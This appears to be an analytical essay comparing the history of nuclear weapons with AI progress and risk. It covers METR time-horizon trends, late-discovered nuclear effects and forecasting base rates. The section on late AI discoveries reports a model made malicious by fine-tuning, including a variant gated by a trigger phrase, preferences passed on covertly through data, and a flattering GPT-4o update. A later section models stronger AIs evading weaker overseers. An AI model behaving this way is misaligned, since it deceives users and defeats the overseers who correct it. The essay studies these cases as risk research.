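If each fission causes an average of *k* more, a single fission leads to a total of two when *k* is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9, and a hundred when it is 0.99. When *k* reaches 1, the total has no limit. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago first took a reactor past that point on 2 December 1942. Its *k* was about 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until they shut it down. A bomb has a much higher *k* and much less time between fissions, so the whole reaction takes about a millionth of a second.

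Whether AI research has anything like a *k* can now be partly tested. The evaluator METR investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably accounted for most of the gain. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

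Several people read the finding as a sign that AI is close to going critical. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound. In the simple pile model, a doubling corresponds to a *k* of 0.5, at which the loop amplifies what people put in but never runs away. But as *k* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the speed-up grows from twofold to tenfold, and little further improvement is needed for *k* to pass 1.

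Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the METR report shows that the first link is much stronger than expected. The second link is doubtful because researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and extra AI assistants are of limited use if they all have to wait for the same chips. In Davidson's opinion, a twofold speed-up without an obvious shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views of this bottleneck, but the bottleneck could still slow progress later. Davidson ends up much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. These changes in confidence seem about right, given how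 much of the evidence is secret.

### Twelve years of warning

Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, made his "moonshine" remark at a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in London, read about the speech in the next day's newspaper and was annoyed. Within weeks, while crossing a street, he realized that an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction.

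Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 without knowing which element could sustain one. He had the British Admiralty keep the patent secret and spent years testing the wrong materials. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that the secrecy no longer seemed necessary. Chemists in Berlin were splitting uranium that same week. When Szilard heard about it in January, he hurriedly withdrew the letter.

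By the spring of 1939, several teams had shown that splitting uranium releases spare neutrons. That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by Leo Szilard, warning that a bomb might be possible. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. Their estimate was far too low (the Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms of enriched uranium), but it persuaded the British government that the project was worth trying.

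Even Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had less than twelve years of warning before the Trinity test in July 1945, and for the first five he could not have known whether the danger was real. Other specialists had six and a half years, starting with the discovery of fission in December 1938. The public had no warning, because physicists in Britain and America stopped publishing in 1940 and their governments kept the project secret. Even Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

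A new technology can look sudden to a country's leaders and gradual to the few hundred people building it. This gap is a more useful part of the history than Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine", a favourite story among people who worry about AI. His mistake shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is possible, but experts have also correctly dismissed plenty of ideas, and those cases are rarely retold.

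### How fast AI is improving

AI has far more measurements than the bomb ever did. The best known come from METR, which times human experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a curve fitted to the results gives each model's chance of success on tasks of a given length. In a common form of that curve,

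chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where *t* is how long the task takes a person and *b* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, and METR calls *h* the model's time horizon. It measures how difficult the tasks are and not how long the model can work alone.

METR (2026) found in January that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since the record began in 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. METR updated the measure in November with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.6-fold when it doubles every 196 days.

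AI capabilities have grown at an increasing rate, with no single leap like the one in 1945, but the growth has still surprised people. In January 2026 Cotra, who had been following the trend closely, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too low. The estimate for that model was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks.

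The time horizons are less certain than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but that a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Equal steps on the scale may also not be equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all the same difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. If so, nobody can say for certain whether AI ability has jumped, because a jump on one scale could be an ordinary step on another.

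Progress is also much slower on work that a computer can't grade. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

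Companies' internal records support the same conclusion. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed, without help, tasks from researchers that would take a person two to four hours. The rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models to users. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests at 80 percent reliability are 33 times those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times those seen inside Google.

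Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a one-week horizon as a week of ordinary office work, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, since a success rate that doubles in seven months is rising fast. Another doubling in the next seven months would bring it to 92 percent, so the percentage will have to flatten even if the agents keep improving at the same pace.

The clearest candidate for a jump in capability is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Some people see Mythos as a one-off step in an otherwise steady trend, but Mowshowitz argues that the whole trend looks steeper once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. After a one-off step, progress would continue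 at its earlier pace, while a steeper trend would mean that later capabilities arrive sooner than previously forecast.

### What a smooth curve can hide

Seven months and 7,000 years aren't directly comparable, because the size of a discontinuity, measured in years of progress, depends on how fast the technology was improving before. Explosives had doubled in power about every 500 years, so a modest improvement would have counted as centuries of progress. If an ability doubles every 3.6 months, being seven months ahead means being almost four times better. For AI to jump even ten years ahead at that pace, it would have to improve about ten-billion-fold at once. By this measure, AI could go from harmless to catastrophic without a discontinuity, as the American arsenal did between 1946 and 1960.

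Steady progress can also have sudden effects when it crosses a threshold. The first aeroplanes flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later. Aeroplanes got faster each year, but this didn't shorten the Atlantic crossing until 1919, when one could carry enough fuel to cross without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as liners. In 1957 long-range missiles brought a similar jump, cutting the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours by aircraft to 24 minutes.

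Tasks with many steps behave in a similar way. Suppose a cyberattack has 32 steps, like the simulated one that Britain's AI Security Institute uses, and an agent has to get every step right at the first attempt. An agent that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time will complete the attack in 3 percent of attempts. With 95 percent reliability per step, it will complete 19 percent, and with 99 percent, 72 percent. Someone testing single steps would see only gradual improvement while the attack went from very unlikely to succeed to likely. Real agents can retry failed steps, which makes the change less sharp, unless a defender catches them at the first mistake.

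Some thresholds can be predicted. Grace notes that anyone who followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the leap of 1957, because the width of the Atlantic was known. Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they added each layer to their pile and worked out in advance which layer would take it past the critical point. They could do this because they knew from theory what to measure and where the critical point was. Nobody has such a theory for AI. METR can measure how quickly task lengths are growing, but it can't say at what length AI would let a novice make a pathogen, or a group of agents could stay hidden inside a company for a year.

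## Effects of nuclear weapons that were discovered only after use and testing

Fermi's team could predict which layer would make their pile go critical, but the people who built nuclear weapons repeatedly encountered effects they hadn't allowed for. Some appeared within hours of a test, while one went undiscovered for 38 years. If a technology's largest effect can stay hidden that long, a forecast based only on AI's known dangers may omit the worst one. But physicists ruled out the most frightening possible effect by calculation, so some effects can be assessed in advance.

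### Fallout and the Castle Bravo test

Scientists expected from the beginning that nuclear explosions would produce fallout, the radioactive debris that comes down afterward, but nobody knew how much would come down or where. Frisch and Peierls warned in 1940 that the wind would spread radioactive material and that a bomb would probably kill many civilians.

Early experience with hydrogen bombs was misleading. The "Mike" device exploded at ground level in 1952, yet researchers could account for only about 5 percent of its debris, according to *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013). The most likely explanation seemed to be that the cloud had carried nearly all of it into the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where fine particles would stay until they had lost most of their radioactivity.

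The United States exploded its next hydrogen device, Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The forecasters had added three safety margins. They counted fallout for 12 hours instead of 6, included particles down to 70 micrometres across instead of 100, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. They predicted that the inhabited islands would be safe. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was landing on the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. Some 665 islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat received too much radiation, and one of the crew died that September, as the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) recounts.

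The safety margins didn't help because the forecasters were wrong about the shape of the cloud. They had expected a column of debris 15 miles wide below the stratosphere. The real cloud spread to about 100 miles across at the top and was full of pulverised coral in grains far too heavy to stay up. Extending the danger zone by about 40 miles would have included Rongelap. Kunkle and Ristvet reject the popular story that a change in the wind was to blame, since the low-level winds played no direct part in contaminating the atoll.

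Bravo's designers had made a separate mistake about its yield. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons, and the device produced 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the error to the designers underestimating how much the lithium in the fuel would contribute. In most accounts, the problem was lithium-7, the more common form of the metal, which the designers supposedly treated as inert. But fast neutrons can split it and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily.

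Bates and Chadwick (2024) argue in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that this explanation is false. When Los Alamos simulated Bravo with modern weapons codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield. The rival laboratory at Livermore got similar results with its own codes, though outsiders can't check either set. People believed the explanation because the accepted value for the rate at which neutrons make tritium from lithium-7 rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the error lay elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the reason may never be fully understood. Two laboratories with strong reasons to understand their own weapons can't say for certain why the prediction was wrong by a factor of more than two.

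### Electromagnetic pulse and radiation belts

On 9 July 1962, 17 years after Trinity, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton device called Starfish Prime about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, some 700 miles from Hawaii. There is hardly any air at that height to carry a blast, but gamma rays from the explosion struck the upper atmosphere and knocked electrons off its molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bent the paths of these electrons, and as they turned they gave off a short, intense burst of radio energy called an electromagnetic pulse.

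The Starfish Prime nuclear test produced a much stronger electromagnetic pulse than scientists had predicted, according to Discover's *The 50th anniversary of Starfish Prime*. The pulse blew out hundreds of street lights in Hawaii and cut off telephones. Earlier estimates had missed the role of Earth's magnetic field, which the Los Alamos physicist Conrad Longmire worked out only after the test.

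Other electrons from the explosion stayed in space, where Earth's magnetic field trapped them in an artificial radiation belt. Small tests in 1958 had already made such belts, but National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space* reports that this one was stronger than predicted and lasted at least ten years. NASA counts seven satellites lost within months.

An old weapon can acquire new effects because the world around it changes. At the time of the Trinity test in 1945, nobody could have predicted that nuclear weapons would damage satellites, however good their physics, because the first satellite was still 12 years away. Similarly, the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion does more harm the more a country relies on electronics.

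### Ozone loss

The fireball of a nuclear explosion is hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides. Large explosions lift these gases into the stratosphere, where they destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The second reaction restores the nitric oxide (NO) that the first one used up, so a single NO molecule can destroy many ozone molecules. The chemist Paul Crutzen described this cycle in 1970. Other scientists then studied it because they were worried about supersonic airliners, which would release the same gases at high altitude, and researchers applied it to nuclear war only after that. In 1975, 30 years after Trinity, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would destroy 30 to 70 percent of the ozone over the northern hemisphere.

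The weapons tests had not clearly shown that nuclear explosions deplete ozone, because governments spread the tests over many years and ozone levels vary enough naturally to hide a modest loss.

Estimates of ozone loss later fell because the superpowers had replaced many of their largest warheads with smaller ones whose fireballs don't rise as high. The estimates rose again when researchers found that smoke from burning cities would also destroy ozone by heating the stratosphere.

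### The fires that war planners left out

Fire was a known effect of nuclear weapons from their first use, when it burned more than four square miles of Hiroshima. Yet for the next half century, American war planners calculated the damage from nuclear weapons almost entirely from blast. Lynn Eden, who studies organisations at Stanford, investigated why in *Whole World on Fire* (2004).

Eden traces the omission to the Second World War, when American air force officers wanted to destroy particular factories with high explosive. They recruited engineers who knew how much pressure it takes to knock down a wall, and the engineers' methods carried over to nuclear weapons. Fire research got much less money and attention. Planners therefore considered fire too unpredictable to include, which gave them a reason not to pay for the research that might have made it predictable. Eden estimates that a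 300-kiloton bomb over the Pentagon would set fire to 40 to 65 square miles.

The planners had a reasonable defence. An officer who must be sure of destroying a missile factory will rely on blast, which depends less on the weather and on what happens to be inside the buildings. But a method that guarantees a minimum of destruction is a bad way to estimate how many people will die. The habit seems to have lasted. US Defense Department assessments have covered only "prompt military effects" such as blast and local fallout, says Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

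### How scientists found nuclear winter

Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out in 1982 that a nuclear war would start huge forest fires and fill the air with smoke. They didn't say whether the smoke would warm or cool the ground. In 1983, 38 years after Hiroshima, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues argued that burning cities would produce even more smoke, that the soot would reach the stratosphere, and that the darkness below would bring freezing temperatures.

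Several things had kept scientists from recognizing that smoke from a nuclear war could cool the climate. War planners ignored fire, climate models were new, and governments tested their weapons in deserts and on atolls, where there is little to burn. Hiroshima and Nagasaki did burn, but they produced less than 5 percent of the smoke from the air raids on Japan, and even the total was too small for anyone to tell whether it cooled the climate.

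Later work moved the estimate both ways. Large studies in the 1980s moderated the most extreme forecasts of freezing. Then in 2007 a team led by Alan Robock ran a much better model over a simulated decade, where one of the 1980s models had covered only 40 days. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, describe the result. Sunlight heats the soot, the warm air carries it higher, and it stays out of reach of the rain for years. For a regional war, the amount of soot fell by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every seven years, so half of it would still be there after

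7 × ln 2 ≈ 4.9 years

### The dispute over soot

The estimate of 5 billion deaths by Xia and colleagues rests on 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. For a war between India and Pakistan they used 5 to 47 million tonnes, as Wilson and colleagues note. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the main dissenters, expect fires to make less soot and spread it less widely. Both sides are estimating a product of several uncertain numbers:

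soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that turns to soot × share of soot that rises high enough

In 2018 Reisner's team modelled a regional war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, for which Robock's group had assumed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere. They simulated one fire in detail, in a landscape based on a suburb of Atlanta, and scaled up the result. This gave about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, fairly close to Robock's figure, but only about 0.2 million tonnes reached the stratosphere. Nearly all of the 25-fold gap comes from the fraction of soot that rises that high.

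Robock and his colleagues objected that an American suburb contains much less fuel than the middle of an Indian or Pakistani city, and that the simulation was too short for a firestorm to develop. They also pointed out that smoke from recent forest fires has reached the stratosphere. The Los Alamos team stood by its result. The fuel objection is strong because the war in question would burn dense cities, but it doesn't show that those cities would loft as much soot as Robock's group assumed.

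The two sides disagree much less about the climate. Robock and colleagues list several other models that produced similar cooling from the regional war, including one from Livermore, a weapons laboratory. The National Academies committee also judged in its 2025 report that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about the fires, ecosystems and how societies would respond. The committee ran no models of its own, and its instructions excluded radioactive fallout. The unknowns it lists include how much fuel modern cities contain, how well rubble burns, how high the smoke would rise and how quickly rain would wash it out. It wants research groups to run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists routinely do.

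Ross observes that most university scientists have long expected severe cooling, while most scientists at the laboratories that design American warheads have doubted it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a nuclear winter would harm a country even if its first strike succeeded. Robock's side has commitments too, since its 2023 paper calls for eliminating nuclear weapons. These loyalties are a good reason to want an independent review, but they don't show which side is right about smoke.

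The United Nations has appointed its first scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026). Until someone has better data on large urban fires, the panel will face the same gap in the evidence. Scientists still disagree about how high the smoke would rise, forty-four years after Crutzen and Birks's paper.

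### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942, three years before the first nuclear explosion, Robert Oppenheimer met a small group of physicists at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. Edward Teller asked whether an explosion might make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy, which might heat the neighbouring air until it fused as well, and so on around the world. Hans Bethe checked the numbers and soon concluded that it wouldn't happen.

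The best-known version of the argument is a Los Alamos report of August 1946, LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, C. Marvin and Teller. It compares the energy that a patch of very hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as its electrons gave off X-rays:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

If the factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. If it falls below 1, the reaction could spread.

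Nitrogen is a poor fusion fuel because each nucleus has seven protons, so two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, so Konopinski and colleagues deliberately assumed a very high rate. They still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor was smallest, about 1.6, at just over 10 million electronvolts per particle, or more than 100 billion degrees, which is roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of an atomic bomb. At such temperatures, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which makes the real margin wider.

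The margin of 1.6 is smaller than the factor by which the Bravo prediction was wrong, but it was calculated using the most pessimistic assumption about nitrogen and a temperature that no bomb could reach. At realistic temperatures the margin was far larger. Konopinski and colleagues still asked for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

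After interviewing Arthur Compton, who led the early bomb research, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe replied in 1976 that nobody had ever calculated such a probability, because the reaction was impossible. Buck's account also fits badly with Compton's 1956 memoir, in which he recalls agreeing with Oppenheimer that they must not build the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea. All three accounts date from long after the event, but Bethe's is the most plausible, since LA-602 gives safety factors but no probability of disaster.

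The calculation worked because atmospheric ignition depended on one reaction that obeyed known laws. Physicists could assume the worst about whatever they had not measured and still get a reassuring answer. They could not do this for the fallout from the Castle Bravo test, which depended on winds, coral and the shape of the cloud, and they still cannot do it for the effects of burning cities. The calculation also required someone to think of the danger first. Teller raised the possibility of igniting the atmosphere in 1942, but no one at Berkeley seems to have considered that smoke from burning cities could darken the sky.

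### Were most surprises bad news?

| Effect | When scientists recognised its scale | Years after Trinity | Could a single test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range fallout | 1954 | 9 | Yes, at ground level |
| Strong electromagnetic pulse and lasting radiation belts | 1962 | 17 | Yes, in space |
| Ozone loss | 1975 | 30 | No, it would take many large explosions |
| Nuclear winter | 1983 | 38 | No, it would take a war against cities |

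Each of these discoveries raised the estimated harm. The effects all act at a distance from the target, through the air, the magnetic field or the climate. The two that no single test could reveal took the longest to find. Weapons designers learned a lot about individual bombs from tests, but very little about a war with thousands of them.

But these four cases are a biased sample, because people write more about unpleasant surprises than pleasant ones. Four of the six shots in the Castle series, including Bravo, exceeded their predicted yields by more than half. The other two fell short, and one of them, Koon, produced about a tenth of its predicted yield. Long studies of the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors have found no clear increase in inherited defects, which many people had feared.

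Commander Pate, the weather officer for the Castle tests, overestimated the effect of hydrogen bombs on the weather and underestimated the danger from fallout. He thought a bomb might set off a typhoon, but a study during the tests found no significant effect on the weather. He was also among the strongest believers that the stratosphere would hold the fallout. He wanted to relax the rule that winds had to blow it away from inhabited islands, but his superiors kept the rule.

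A forecaster therefore can't use the four cases to estimate how often new technologies have hidden effects or how bad those effects usually are. The cases do show that competent people can overlook a very large effect for decades, and that a technology's known harms may not be its main ones.

Testing weapons one at a time also limited the harm from most mistakes. Bravo injured hundreds of people and was terrible for the islanders, and Starfish Prime wrecked a handful of satellites, but a war would have done far more damage. The public reaction to Bravo helped bring about the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere and in space.

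### What AI developers found out late

AI developers learn much about their models only after training them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humanity. It gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions. One variant misbehaved only when the question contained a trigger phrase, so tests without the phrase would not have revealed the problem.

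A few months later, *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, reported that one model can pick up another's preferences from data that doesn't mention them. They prompted a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. A person checking the training data would have seen only numbers. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same original model.

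In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter people and encourage their bad ideas. The company's tests and small trials with users had looked good, though a few expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release, after users complained.

AI models can also gain abilities that their developers did not plan. Anthropic said it had not specifically trained Claude Mythos Preview to hack as well as it did in April 2026, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning.

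AI developers found these problems within days or months rather than decades, which is an advantage over nuclear weapons. They can run a model millions of times, and outsiders can experiment on it too. But an update to a popular chatbot reaches hundreds of millions of people almost at once, whereas Bravo was a single device on a remote atoll.

Most of the AI cases so far resemble Bravo and Starfish Prime, because people discovered the effect by running a system and observing what it did. An AI counterpart to nuclear winter would appear only when a great many systems interacted, or after governments and companies depended on them. Testing one model at a time would be as unlikely to reveal it as single explosions were to reveal nuclear winter. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a small example of the problem, because it required hundreds of agents sharing information.

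### Tegmark's Compton constant

In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system, as Manhattan Project scientists had calculated the risk that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. He called this probability the "Compton constant" and estimated it at 90 percent. He argued that if several companies published their figures, governments would find it easier to agree on safety rules.

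The work behind this is *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark wrote with three students at MIT. It treats supervision as a game between a weaker AI system, which checks, and a stronger one, which tries to get away with something. Chess ratings provide the mathematics. If the stronger player is *d* points ahead, the weaker player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

At a gap of 400 points, this comes to 1 in 11. The study then calculated how much a chain of overseers could help, each checking a slightly stronger system. At the same 400-point gap, oversight succeeded about 52 percent of the time in a debate game and 9 to 14 percent in the other three games.

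The 90 percent figure is much less reliable than the atmospheric calculation. LA-602 relied on known physics and worst-case assumptions, whereas Tegmark's number is extrapolated from games between existing language models to systems that don't exist. It also depends on the assumption that a failure of oversight leads to catastrophe, although a model might escape supervision and do little harm, and human overseers might have defences that the games leave out. The estimate is structured more like predictions of nuclear winter, which depend on a chain of uncertain factors.

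The proposal is still a good one, because critics can correct a published calculation. Reisner's team could challenge one term in the soot estimate because Robock's group had stated it. The main alternative is to ask people for their opinions. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI causes extinction or something equally bad. Nobody can check the reasoning behind such answers, so it is hard to know what would change them.

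### Nuclear winter as the better comparison

Security researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue in *Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article republished by Stanford, that AI is better compared to nuclear winter than to a sudden nuclear attack. Both AI and nuclear winter, they argue, disrupt global systems in complex and uncertain ways. Their examples for AI are disinformation, political polarisation and synthetic media that weaken people's shared sense of what is true. They worry that treating AI as an all-or-nothing threat will revive the thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

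The history of late discoveries supports part of this argument. Most of the effects that scientists overlooked were indirect, and a forecaster who imagines only a sudden attack by AI could repeat the mistake of war planners who counted blast damage and ignored fire. But the comparison offers only limited reassurance, because nuclear winter is the effect that could kill the most people. The article's examples, polarisation and fake videos, do real damage but are much less severe than famine. Someone who expects them to kill millions would have to explain how, for instance by showing that they make a war more likely or an epidemic harder to stop.

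## How much one precedent can add to an estimate of AI risk

The nuclear precedent can improve some parts of an estimate of AI risk, but only by a limited amount. An actuary estimating how often lorries crash can count millions of journeys, whereas this precedent is a single technology, which people chose for the comparison because it was so destructive.

### One case, chosen because it was extreme

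Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, warns against fitting expectations too closely to this single case. He compares it to another traveller's account of a nearby country, which may contain useful hints but is not a map. The record provides somewhat more than one case of how hard a bomb was to build, because all five major powers in the Second World War tried and only the United States, with British help, succeeded in time. But there is only one history of what happens once such weapons exist.

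The history of nuclear weapons depended on a few people. In 1941 the British sent the Americans a report explaining how a bomb could work, but Lyman Briggs, who ran the American programme, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and helped persuade the Americans to speed up. Ord thinks individuals like these may have changed the date of the first bomb by a year or more. If the bomb had arrived a year later, the war with Japan would probably have been over. The first nuclear attack might then have come in a later war, between countries that both had the bomb, or not at all.

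Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) faced the same problem in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies the failed attempts of the 1940s to put atomic energy under international control. One large shock could have changed the outcome, so they advise examining the many decisions within the period rather than using the outcome as the main evidence. For nuclear risk, this means giving more weight to the separate crises and false alarms than to the fact that no one has used the bomb since 1945. But these incidents are not independent, since most involved the same two governments.

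Selection bias is a separate problem. If one new technology in a hundred could cause a disaster worse than any on record, a writer looking for a frightening comparison would find that one. The same writer would find an equally good example if the share were one in five. So a forecaster can infer almost nothing about how common such technologies are from the fact that a dramatic example exists.

### Seven technologies that people feared

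One remedy is to list other technologies that people once expected to cause a catastrophe, including those that didn't.

| Technology | What people feared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Aircraft would gas whole cities | Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. Nobody gassed Europe's cities from the air in the Second, but Nazi Germany murdered more than 2 million people in gas chambers |
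| Bombers | Air raids would destroy a country within weeks | Conventional bombing killed about 1.7 million civilians in six countries in the Second World War |
| Nuclear weapons | A war would end civilisation | Two bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people in 1945, and nobody has used one in war since |
| Biological weapons | Armies or terrorists would start great epidemics | Japanese attacks in China killed thousands of people and perhaps hundreds of thousands, but no known attack has started a pandemic |
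| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | A laboratory would release a new disease | No confirmed epidemic in about fifty years |
| Cyber weapons | Attacks would cut off a country's power, water and money | Local blackouts and billions of dollars of damage, with very few known deaths |
| Particle colliders | A collision would create a black hole or something else that destroyed the Earth | Nothing |

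Some of these fears were partly right. In 1937 British officials expected bombing to kill 600,000 people in the first 60 days of a war. Ord puts British deaths from area bombing at 60,000 for the whole war, but he also counts 400,000 each in Germany and Japan and 500,000 in the Soviet Union. The officials greatly overestimated British deaths, but they were much less wrong about what bombers could do. Zaidi and Dafoe think the campaign to put aviation under international control may be the next best analogy after the bomb.

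Recombinant DNA is harder to classify. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments, and the following year scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. American authorities relaxed their version within a few years. No epidemic followed, which could mean either that the danger was small or that the precautions worked. Later genetic techniques have also raised fears about engineered pathogens. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that in 2024 leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life, because such organisms might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

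Only nuclear weapons clearly raised capacity above the record, so the simplest base rate is one in seven, or 14 percent. That rate depends on the list. Some people would also count biological weapons, since an engineered pathogen might kill more people than any past disaster. Others would leave out colliders and recombinant DNA, which nobody built as weapons, or add major inventions that hardly anyone expected to cause a catastrophe.

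| Technologies admitted | Counting only nuclear weapons | Counting biological weapons too |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 14% | 29% |
| The five weapons | 20% | 40% |
| The seven plus 43 other inventions | 2% | 4% |

These choices are all defensible, but the base rate varies twentyfold among them. If the forecaster instead counts the technologies that caused a disaster deadlier than any before it, the count is zero in every row.

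The list also depends on what people remember. It leaves out forgotten scares, which would lower the rate if included, and harms that few people saw coming. Almost nobody feared the cigarette-rolling machine when it appeared in the 1880s, but tobacco killed roughly 100 million people in the twentieth century, more than the Second World War. These deaths were spread over many decades, so whether they belong in the count depends on what the forecaster means by catastrophe.

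### Likenesses and differences

Governments often reason from a single past case, and scholars have studied the mistakes they make. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) for officials. They recommend first writing down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, and then how it resembles and differs from the past case.

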